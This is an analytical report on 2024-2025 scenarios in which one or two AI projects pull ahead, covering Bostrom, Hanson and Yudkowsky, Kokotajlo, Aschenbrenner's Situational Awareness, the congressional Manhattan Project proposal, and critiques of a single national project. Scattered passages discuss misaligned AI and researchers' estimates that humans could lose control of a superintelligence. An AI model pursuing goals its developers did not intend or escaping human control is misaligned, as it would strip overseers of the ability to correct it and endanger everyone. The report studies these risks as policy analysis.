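# AI Scenarios of 2024 and 2025 in Which One or Two Projects Pull Ahead

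## The idea of a single winning project before 2024

In 2024 and 2025 a handful of authors wrote detailed accounts of how the race to build superhuman artificial intelligence might go. Two of the most widely read are "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the first as an essay series in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, published the second with four co-authors in April 2025. Both describe a near future in which only one American project and one Chinese project matter much. In AI 2027 these are the fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent. People were already arguing in 2008 about whether such a race would have one winner, or almost one.

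In this report, a scenario is a dated causal story in which, for example, a company finishes a certain system in a given month and this causes something else to happen by the summer. It differs from a point forecast because an author can find the story worth writing even while thinking the exact sequence improbable, and from a recommendation because an author can describe an outcome they would hate to see. Every scenario also makes a polarity assumption, which is an assumption about whether one, two or many projects or powers matter. This assumption is easy to leave unargued because a story needs few actors to be readable.

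Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and the takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. Projects need compute, the computing power to train and run AI. Training produces a file of learned numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. A project's lead is the number of months a trailing project needs to reach the leader's current level. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended, so a project can win the race and still not control what it has built.

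Two further terms describe what winning might mean. A decisive strategic advantage is a position strong enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. If it does, the result may be a singleton. Nick Bostrom introduced that term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can ward off any threat to its own supremacy.

### Three ways for a field to narrow

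Consolidation, the narrowing of the field to one or two leading projects, can happen in several ways. A project's lead can grow without anyone planning it, because its AI speeds up its research, which produces better AI that speeds up the research further, until rivals can no longer compete. (Later authors express this speedup as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a project's algorithmic research goes with its AIs than with humans alone.) Companies can also merge, pooling their staff and compute. Or a state can seize a company or combine several into a national project, a single AGI effort that one government runs or closely directs. In the United States, the obvious legal tool is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies' production and resources for national defense.

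These routes are worth separating because an objection to one may not apply to the others. Even if ideas leak too quickly for any lead to grow, a president can still order a single project. One route can also lead to another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on what the first AGI project might turn into, considers a private company the kind of project least likely to become a de facto world government. The company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor it, and can take it over once the company's strength becomes clear. On that view, a large enough private lead makes a state order more likely.

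### Takeoff speed against the usual gap

The older literature was mostly about a lead that grows by itself. Bostrom gave the standard version in "Superintelligence" (2014), which mainly compares how long the takeoff lasts with how far apart in time rivals usually are.

How much a six-month lead over the second-best project matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts one month, the leader will have had superintelligence for five months when the rival reaches human level. If it lasts five years, the rival starts its own takeoff when the leader is a tenth of the way through. Both projects then advance together for four and a half years, and the leader may never be far enough ahead to dictate terms.

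To estimate the usual gap between rivals, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted badly. The runner-up was about 49 months behind on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb and 60 on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads, but only about four months behind on satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one month on putting a human into space. So rivals tend to be months or a few years apart. Bostrom concluded that two projects would almost never go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasted days or weeks, that several probably would if it lasted many years, and that anything in between could go either way. The takeoff in AI 2027 falls in between, lasting a year or so according to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

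There are only six cases, and all of them required factories, test sites and state budgets. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might resemble AI more closely. He gave the example of public-key cryptography, which academics discovered in 1976 and 1978 but British government cryptographers had known since the early 1970s. A group can evidently keep a lead secret for some years when the invention can be worked out entirely on paper.

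One project may win outright even if its takeoff overlaps with a rival's, because progress may be uneven within the takeoff. In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement is the effort going into a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. At what he called the crossover, the system begins to contribute more of that effort than its developers and the outside world combined. If a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months up to the crossover and three months from there to strong superintelligence, and the rival is six months behind, the two takeoffs overlap for six months. The leader still finishes in month twelve, three months before the rival reaches its crossover.

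One of his worked examples has a system that doubles in capability every 18 months before the crossover, while resistance keeps falling as capability rises. If I is the system's capability and c the constant effort from outside, then

dI/dt = (c + I) · I

after the crossover, which comes when I equals c. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and just short of 18 months the system is a thousand times as capable as at the crossover. On the same curve a rival six months behind would at that moment stand at less than four times the crossover level. Everything here hangs on the assumed shape of the resistance, as Bostrom acknowledged; he offered the curve as an illustration. But it makes clear why a modest lead in months could become an enormous one in capability.

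Bostrom saw obstacles for a leading project. Copying the leader helps laggards, though perhaps less once they are too far behind to understand what they are copying. In 2014 he also already expected governments to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff. A leader might also not use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use that monopoly to make itself ruler of the world.

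### Do ideas stay in one place?

In a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, debated whether one project could ever get so far ahead. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself explosively. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". According to a summary of his position reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, "fast" meant weeks or hours. "Local" is the important word for the number of projects, because it implies that the increase would happen within one project.

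Hanson criticized the idea by imagining a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools. It sells almost nothing and stays closed until it can dominate most industries. He asked whether anyone would invest in it. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could improve one another, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

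Hanson then listed what affects the best competitor's lead over the rest. The lead grows when resources are unequal and when each win makes the next one easier. It shrinks when information leaks, when shared technical standards let rivals use what leaks, and when trade passes some of the winner's gains to its suppliers. In his reading of history, farming and industry spread their benefits far more evenly than the earliest big innovations did, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. He expected AI to go the same way, with many projects growing together.

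Yudkowsky answered that AIs would have little to trade. Two systems of different design that each learn what an apple is will store that knowledge in forms the other cannot read, and learning it afresh is usually easier than importing it. Hanson replied that this describes visionaries at conferences, who each favor their own architecture, and that developers of commercial software try much harder to make it compatible. Both points have some merit, but Yudkowsky's is too narrow because it concerns only what finished AIs have learned. A rival laboratory gains at least as much from learning how the leader trains its system, and employees can take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

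Yudkowsky also said that his argument did not depend on a takeoff of one week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson answered that the world might then notice after one year and have another year to destroy the AI. By this point they were disagreeing about security rather than the nature of intelligence, and Yudkowsky thought that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of.

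When Bostrom's book came out, Hanson asked again what would let one small project innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, given that the rest of the world was already innovating as well as it could. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, included a rough estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant objected that the team need not match the whole economy if it could match the armies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump, especially a surprising one, could give somebody a decisive advantage. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he thought a dominant firm was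 more likely to have its assets confiscated than to conquer anyone. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing in August 2014, likewise expected a slow takeoff to leave many powers in place, because commercial developers would license copies and competitors would have time to catch up.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

By the end of the 2010s many people in the field had settled on a gradual picture, for which Christiano's phrase was "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". They took it to follow that no single project would get a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the picture and denied that this followed. He put the chance of one project gaining such an advantage, even in a gradual takeoff, at 30 percent or more. The argument goes roughly like this:

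1. In the industrial era a technological lead of thirty years was enough to beat everyone. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and several times the strongest nation could have defeated the entire world of thirty years before.
2. If change comes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months does the same work.
3. Leads of that size are common in technology.
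4. A project can hold on to one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

The fourth step was meant to answer Hanson's question. Every project can use public discoveries, but a hoarder can also use its own private ones, so it has access to more than any rival does, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to speed up 10 or 100 times along with the research, since people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

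Christiano was not persuaded, because he thought AI progress came mostly from compute, energy, data and other software, and much less from a few brilliant people talking in a room. He argued that a project that needs all those inputs must trade for them, and that in a booming economy the projects that trade will outgrow one that keeps its inventions to itself. Kokotajlo conceded some of this but suggested that a government could tax that economy and give the proceeds to a closed project.

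In a later review of his own post, he identified a different mistake as the serious one. He wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as public research pushes all projects, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

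In an invented example, a follower gains 100 new ideas a year and lacks 100 that the leader has kept secret, so it is one year behind. If research everywhere speeds up tenfold and the leader's secret ideas double to 200, the follower needs about ten weeks to gain that many. By Kokotajlo's second step, a tenfold speed-up calls for a lead of three years.

He concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a single winner was possible. He held that leads of the necessary size were common and would suffice if they lasted, and he guessed that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably be in a position to win. He thought the company would not have to defeat a state in war, because it might capture one from within, by lobbying and worse. When a reader asked whether the lead in ideas might be what counts after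 all, he answered "maybe" and called his model janky.

The review does not settle how much of the leader's progress comes from inside its own project. If nearly all of it comes from public research, the lead disappears as progress speeds up. But if the leader's own AIs produce nearly all of it, the lead stays the same in months while the gap in capability grows very large. Kokotajlo was the lead author of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of the second kind. The general dispute has changed little since the review. RAND, the American policy research organization, still describes one camp that expects rivals to catch up by imitation and another that expects a leader to entrench itself, with no shared framework for testing their competing intuitions.

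### The ring

Late in the 2008 debate, Hanson compared the prize to Tolkien's ring of power, lying on a pedestal with a dozen people standing around it. He said that if no deal were possible and someone was about to grab the ring, he would grab it first, provided he thought he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might treat this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. The belief that there will be only one winner therefore gives even decent people a reason to race.

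"AI centralization and the one ring" used the same image to ask what would be wrong with a well-meaning winner. The post allowed that a single project might be unavoidable, or even the best option for keeping safety standards high, but set out only the reasons for worry. It argued that a project able to take over the world would disempower every other country, organization and person, leaving them dependent on its goodwill even if it treated them kindly. Power would also corrupt the winner, mostly by insulating it, because people behave tolerably well when they depend on others about as strong as themselves, and a winner no longer does. Such a project would also attract people who want to control it. The post suggested that having several projects would relieve much of the concern, but not all of it, since even three projects would leave a lot of power in few hands, and the people in control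 might collude.

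## The case for one government project, June 2024 to April 2025

Aschenbrenner, too, feared what a private company might do with superintelligence, and he concluded that the United States government would have to take charge of building it. He argues that automated AI research would lead to a rapid takeoff, that the takeoff would lead to military dominance, that companies could not guard such a technology, and that the state would therefore take it over around 2027 or 2028. Each step needs a separate premise, so a reader can accept the early steps and still reject the last.

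### From automated research to military dominance

The argument starts from the premise that AI will match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner points out that AI needs to master only this one job, and that people do it entirely on computers, by reading papers, thinking of experiments, running them and interpreting the results. By then, he estimates, AI companies will own tens of millions of chips. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, those chips could do the thinking of 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading company in 2024.

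Better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. Ten years at that rate gives five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, and he thinks automated researchers could deliver it in a year or less. He calls this tenfold speedup conservative, since research effort would rise about a million-fold.

The multiplier is so much smaller than the rise in effort because experiments need compute, and the automated researchers would all share the same chips. Aschenbrenner considers this the most serious bottleneck. He credits the best version of the objection to James Bradbury, who argues that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside companies produce most of the progress at the frontier, presumably because academics lack the chips. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics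 worked on other problems and did not know what the companies knew, and that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments on bugs and bad guesses. These replies make a tenfold speed-up plausible but do not establish it.

Ideas also get harder to find, and he addresses this with a rough calculation. Four years of the recent trend make algorithms 100 times as efficient, and over such a period a leading company's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. Once AIs do the research, a hundredfold gain in efficiency lets the company run 100 times as many researchers. It needs only ten times as many to achieve the next hundredfold gain, so each gain more than supplies the researchers for the next. But the calculation counts only one company's staff, and until about 2022 companies published most of their advances and so drew on one another's work. Their stock of chips for experiments also grew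 in those years. If all the inputs together grew more than a hundredfold, the conclusion reverses.

He also describes a slower path, in which AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, more than 3 a year later, and 10 by 2028 or 2029. Either way, a project six months ahead when the multiplier is 10 leads its rival by five years of algorithmic progress at today's pace. This holds only if the leader's own AIs produce the progress and its discoveries don't leak. Kokotajlo's review left open whether these conditions would be met, and the need to prevent leaks explains why so much of Aschenbrenner's essay is about secrecy.

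In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in AI would become a military lead. He expects superintelligent scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years would match a lead of 20 or 30 years today. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead could overcome even a nuclear power, because better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

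Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, and the analogy supports the claim that a lead of years would be decisive. Aschenbrenner also finds it plausible that a lead of mere months would be enough. For that he relies on possibilities the Gulf War does not illustrate, such as superhuman hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces before anyone has time to build new weapons. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the arguments for racing, identifies their underlying premise, that some possible AI technology would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage. Advocates of racing seldom put it that way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", which could mean much less than the ability to dominate everyone.

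Aschenbrenner predicted two or three leading players even before any government stepped in, because he expected training clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and companies had stopped publishing their key methods. He considered China the only serious foreign competitor in building AI. In June 2024 he ranked its models no higher than those of second-tier American companies, but he thought it could catch up. It had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and Huawei's AI chips cost only about two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He thought China still lacked the algorithms but could steal them.

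### Why he thinks companies cannot guard it

A spy could steal either a finished model's weights or the techniques used to train it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner said the theft of an automated researcher's weights worried him most, because a country far behind could use the copy to start its own takeoff and erase the American lead. The theft of techniques was a more immediate worry. He thought the companies were already developing the crucial ones and would leak them to China within 12 to 24 months. He estimated that American export controls made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies, while stolen techniques could be worth as much to them as a cluster 10 to 100 times as large.

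He accepts that companies could withstand ordinary industrial espionage, as quantitative trading firms do even though an employee could reveal their most valuable secrets in an hour's conversation. But he cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that an all-out effort by the Chinese state could probably steal the weights even after a private crash program, and that it would take more or less a government project to bring the probability below ten percent. A government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centers like military bases. It can also accept a 10 percent slowdown in exchange for better security. That trade is worthwhile for a country trying to keep its lead, but a company that makes it falls behind its rivals.

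Aschenbrenner's premise that governments keep secrets better than companies is weaker than his argument needs. His own list of espionage successes includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, and Kokotajlo noted that the Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project. Better security also does not require a merger, because a government could guard three companies as strictly as one, though at greater expense. Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a single project have more to do with command and safety.

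### What he predicts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim in *IV. The Project* "not normative, but descriptive". He expects officials to become frightened around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI helps amateurs make a biological weapon or after investigators find Chinese spies in the leading companies. In his scenario, the government project is under way by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading companies merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). The takeoff follows in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

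He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he does not rule out outright nationalization. AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, so the field would narrow through a merger that the state arranges. As a precedent for the companies' consent, he cites the commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

This step assumes that governments react late and then massively, which Aschenbrenner supports with two cases. In March 2020, within a few weeks of officials dismissing the coronavirus, the United States shut down and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb took longer. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. But the pandemic and the world war were emergencies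 that nobody could overlook. With climate change, which Aschenbrenner mentions only to show that treaties fail, scientists agreed about a danger and no government put its economy on a war footing. For his prediction to come true, officials would have to become more alarmed about AI than they have been about climate change, and within about three years.

Aschenbrenner considers the government project inevitable, so he recommends starting it a couple of years before the takeoff, to leave time to improve security and build a working organization. He also wants a clear chain of command, because chief executives in control of superintelligence could overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and military norms have restrained elected governments for centuries. Finally, he wants the project to have enough of a lead to slow down for safety. Competing companies might all rush through the takeoff,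 but a single project could pause for six months to check whether its AI was safe if it were two years ahead, though not if it were only two months ahead.

Aschenbrenner would include allies in the project: Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and the other NATO democracies for industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Once an American victory was certain, the coalition would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference in exchange for accepting safety rules and limits on proliferation. Two projects therefore race until one wins, and the winner then decides what everyone else may build. This comes close to Bostrom's singleton, although Aschenbrenner hopes very different values could flourish under it.

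Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project could be right even if his recommendation of one is wrong. Somebody might expect Washington to take over the AI companies and work to prevent it, or want a national project and doubt that Washington will manage one. Aschenbrenner leaves open whether the project would be competent. In places he uses the recommendation to support the prediction, as when he argues that no private company should command such a weapon and is then sure that officials in Washington will agree.

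### The Commission's recommendation

The idea reached Congress on November 19, 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created this advisory body in 2000 to examine how trade with China affects national security. All 12 members voted for the report, and the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of this definition describes what most authors call superintelligence. The newsletter post *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* described how the recommendation alarmed AI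 policy researchers.

The Commission asked Congress for two specific actions:

- to give the executive branch broad authority to sign contracts lasting several years, and the money for them, with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, among others;
- to direct the secretary of defense to give items that AI depends on a "DX" rating.

The DX rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the Defense Production Act authorizes. A supplier must fill DX orders before all others.

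In its summary of the chapter on emerging technologies, the Commission argued that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favor. It judged that the United States was ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total compute, and that China was advancing rapidly and had some ability to work around export controls. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum reproduced his comment.

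These are reasons to want an advantage in AI, but the summary contains no argument that one project would do better than several. It also contains no estimate of when AGI might arrive and no evidence of a Chinese program aimed at it. The Commission did not ask any companies to merge. The contracts would go to several firms, and a DX rating would help all of them obtain scarce parts. Congress could have adopted the whole recommendation and still had three or four competing American projects, each with public money. The two measures would consolidate AI development less than the phrase "Manhattan Project" suggested.

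### What a project would run into

Five months later, Harris and Harris (2025) asked in *America's Superintelligence Project* what it would take to build such a project and keep China from stealing or crippling it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies the national security risks of AI. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. They also took former operators through a working data center to look for weaknesses. They concentrated on problems that any version of the project would face, without trying to settle whether the government should own the companies, hire them or merely subsidize them.

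During that visit, one operator said he thought he could destroy a key component of the facility for less than $20,000, and the facility's head of security said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. An attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could thus disable a $2 billion data center. The paper adds that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

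Other weaknesses would take years to remove. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts that could serve as back doors. One Taiwanese firm makes 70 percent of the small controllers that supervise servers and keep running even when the servers are off. The authors calculate that an Arizona factory run by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could produce enough silicon for about 11.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips a year. But TSMC did almost all of its packaging, the step that joins each chip to its memory, in Taiwan, and a packaging plant planned for Arizona was not due until 2028. The authors doubt that anyone can refit an existing data center to withstand attacks by the most capable states, so a secure project would need new buildings. Power is an easier problem. New gas plants took five to seven years, but the authors' sources thought that just over two would suffice if the government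 removed delays from permits, lawsuits and supply problems.

The project would also be hard to staff securely. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading American labs were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris report that Chinese intelligence pressures such people through relatives in China. A project that excluded them would lose much of its talent, so the report proposes faster and more thorough security clearances. Harris and Harris also found existing security at the labs poor. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and said the company left both unfixed for months after staff reported them. The report concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab and that, until this changes,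 "there is no lead for us to lose".

The report is hard to assess because most of its sources are anonymous and the published text blacks out many technical passages, with gaps of random length. The claim that every lab is penetrated is a judgment by former officials and insiders, and the text gives only scattered evidence for it. The supply chain findings are easier to check and matter more for Aschenbrenner's schedule. If secure chips, packaging and buildings take years to produce, a government that starts in 2027 cannot have them ready for a takeoff in 2028.

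Perfect security would leave two problems unsolved. Researchers who work on controlling AI gave the Harrises estimates ranging from 10 to 80 percent for the chance that humans would lose control of a superintelligence. And if the project did keep control, a handful of people would command the superintelligence. The Harrises want several leaders, each responsible for a different aspect of the project, to approve major decisions, and they want overseers to speak directly with the researchers instead of relying on managers. They take the command system for nuclear weapons as a partial model, but admit that nobody has yet designed such oversight for a technology like this. Aschenbrenner presents the government's chain of command as the solution to the danger of private power, whereas the Harrises warn that a political appointee in charge of the project could end up with more power than any leader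 in history.

### How large a single project could get

*How Big Could an "AI Manhattan Project" Get?*, published in July 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated the possible scale of a national effort. It based the budget on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which at their peaks cost about 0.4 percent and 0.8 percent of American GDP a year. With GDP at roughly $30.5 trillion, the Apollo share comes to about $244 billion a year. If the government spent on that scale and also pooled privately owned chips, Epoch thought the project could have computing power equal to 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. That would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

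Round numbers reproduce the result. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Suppose the project keeps its chips 40 percent busy for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

27 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹

The budget and power estimates hold only for chips newer than the H100. Aschenbrenner put the price of an H100 at $20,000 to $25,000 in 2024, so $244 billion would buy only 10 to 12 million. Epoch estimated that the project would need about 7.4 gigawatts, or 274 watts per H100-equivalent. By Harris and Harris's figures, an H100 draws about 1,340 watts including its share of the server, so Epoch's estimate requires hardware about five times as efficient. Epoch thought planned gas plants could supply the electricity if the government used the Defense Production Act to direct it to the project. The supply of chips looks tighter. Harris and Harris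 estimated that at the end of 2024 TSMC could package nearly 11 million H100s a year, almost all in Taiwan, and that Intel could package about 3.5 million more, with much of that capacity in North America.

Epoch concluded that a national project could reach this scale about two years earlier than the existing trend would. Training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so two years amount to a factor of roughly 20, about the same advantage that Aschenbrenner expected from keeping algorithms secret. Consolidation could therefore create a substantial lead over China even if every technique leaked, as long as China could not pool resources to the same extent. The estimate does not include the time and money that the Harrises' security measures would require.

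### Does the argument help to create the race?

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the essay, disputes that his claim is descriptive. It draws on securitization theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when influential people persuade an audience that it threatens survival and so justifies extraordinary measures. On this view, someone who tells officials that superintelligence is a weapon, and that the United States must get it before China does, helps create the dangerous world he describes. The reply relies on work by Nathan Sears (2023), who argued that states repeatedly failed to remove threats to all of humanity because a story about defending the nation, by force and deterrence, won out over one about protecting humanity as a whole.

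There is some evidence that the essay had this kind of influence. Harris and Harris write that Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years and that the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner. Ivanka Trump shared the essay on social media, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that this mattered more than the Commission's report because Donald Trump places so much weight on personal loyalty. But the rivalry with China began before the essay. The United States had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and the Commission's reasons read much like its reasons for competing in batteries and biotechnology. Aschenbrenner probably gave people who already wanted to beat China an idea of how to do it, with a single project and a deadline.

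The Harrises, who sympathize with the project, give the critique its best support. Everyone they asked agreed that a superintelligence cluster would use too much energy to hide, so China would know of the project from the start, speed up its own and try to sabotage the American one. They answer that China may already be pushing about as hard as it can, in which case an American project would provoke little that China wasn't already doing. But their evidence is mostly about infrastructure spending, industrial policy and the secrecy around the Chinese company DeepSeek, none of which shows a state racing for superintelligence. Even if the critique is right about the essay's effects, it doesn't refute the premises, because a prediction can be self-fulfilling and still be correct about what a lead would be worth.

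### The treaty he calls fanciful

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner rejects an early agreement with China because each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. He reasons that two governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could leave them behind for good. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with so many thousands of warheads that secretly building more would have gained neither side much. When warheads are very few or technology is changing fast, a small violation can overturn the balance.

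Aschenbrenner's argument is serious, but it depends on cheating being hard to detect, and large clusters are hard to hide. A country that cannot hide its project from spies would also struggle to hide a violation from inspectors. Harris and Harris suggest building verification into the chips so that neither side would have to trust the other, though they expect this to take years. Better algorithms would weaken such controls by letting smaller, less conspicuous clusters do the same work, and stolen weights would weaken them further. Whether inspectors could catch cheating therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous project needs, which Aschenbrenner does not estimate in his case against a treaty.

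Aschenbrenner's own plan also ends in an agreement, a deal with China once the United States is certain to win. By then China could not enforce the American promise of noninterference, because the United States could overpower it at will. China would have reason to attack the American project while it still could, a danger that Aschenbrenner mentions and hopes the offer will avert. He says the nuclear nonproliferation regime followed this path, with the leading power offering peaceful technology in exchange for restraint. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union turned it down. Washington negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with a Soviet government that by then had thousands of warheads.

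## The case against one government project, December 2024 to spring 2025

Two weeks after the Commission called for a Manhattan Project, Forethought published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar on whether the United States would be better off with one AGI project than with several. Davidson and Hadshar said they were unsure of its methods. They found it very unclear whether centralizing would do good or harm, but guessed harm, because one project would give too few people too much power.

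Davidson and Hadshar used "centralizing" to mean merging all existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, either of which would require a lot of help from the government. Davidson later gave a shorter definition in the comments, calling the field centralized if only one project does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. A regulator who approved every large training run would not make the field centralized in this sense. One commenter objected that rules strict enough to stop a race already put the decisions in one place. But Davidson and Hadshar were worried about control of the resulting model, which a regulator does not gain just by being able to forbid a training run.

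They treated "Western" as nearly the same as "American" because most of Google DeepMind's data centers are in the United States and because they expected AGI to arrive too soon for any other country except China to compete.

### Racing at home and with China

If the American companies merged, they would no longer be tempted to neglect safety to beat one another. Davidson and Hadshar thought this gain was smaller than it looks, because teams can race inside a single project and regulation can restrain separate companies. Competitors also have reasons to expose each other's faults, publish safety research and, if customers can tell which products are safer, sell safer ones. A commenter replied that companies had not competed on safety in this way during 2024 and that little of the research they shared could be applied to products.

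The race with China depends mostly on the size of the American lead, since a country far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Pooling every American chip should lengthen the lead, but other effects could cancel this. In an invented example, the United States is 12 months ahead and a merger saves it six months, for a lead of 18. If China merges its own projects in response and also saves six months, the lead returns to 12. If bureaucracy then delays the merged American project by three months, the lead falls to nine, shorter than before either country merged.

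Besides keeping up, China might blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Davidson and Hadshar mention this possibility, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Aschenbrenner wanted the lead mainly so that the project could pause, but a president who had merged the companies to beat China would find it hard to order a pause, however long the lead.

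Davidson and Hadshar guessed that the race would intensify, but they conceded that China might lack the chips to respond, in which case centralizing would lengthen the lead and make the race less intense. They put no numbers on these effects. Epoch's later estimate of a national project's head start covers only the gain from pooling money and chips.

One reader asked why China should react to a merger rather than to what American AI was able to do. The authors replied that merging American AI efforts into one project would signal to Beijing that Washington considers AGI decisive and may intend to dominate. The stated reason for a merger would therefore matter. A project that the government founded to make AI safe might alarm China less, though the authors thought a project to beat China was much more likely.

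### Whether one project would be slower

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought the most important consideration was that centralizing would massively slow progress in capabilities, and that the note had missed it. Davidson and Hadshar had treated bureaucracy as a drawback because it shortens the lead over China. For someone who mainly fears misaligned AI, it is a benefit because it gives safety researchers more time. Davidson conceded that he and Hadshar had looked at only one side of this. He still did not want a slowdown that made the project generally less competent, because he expected safety to depend on setting priorities well during the takeoff.

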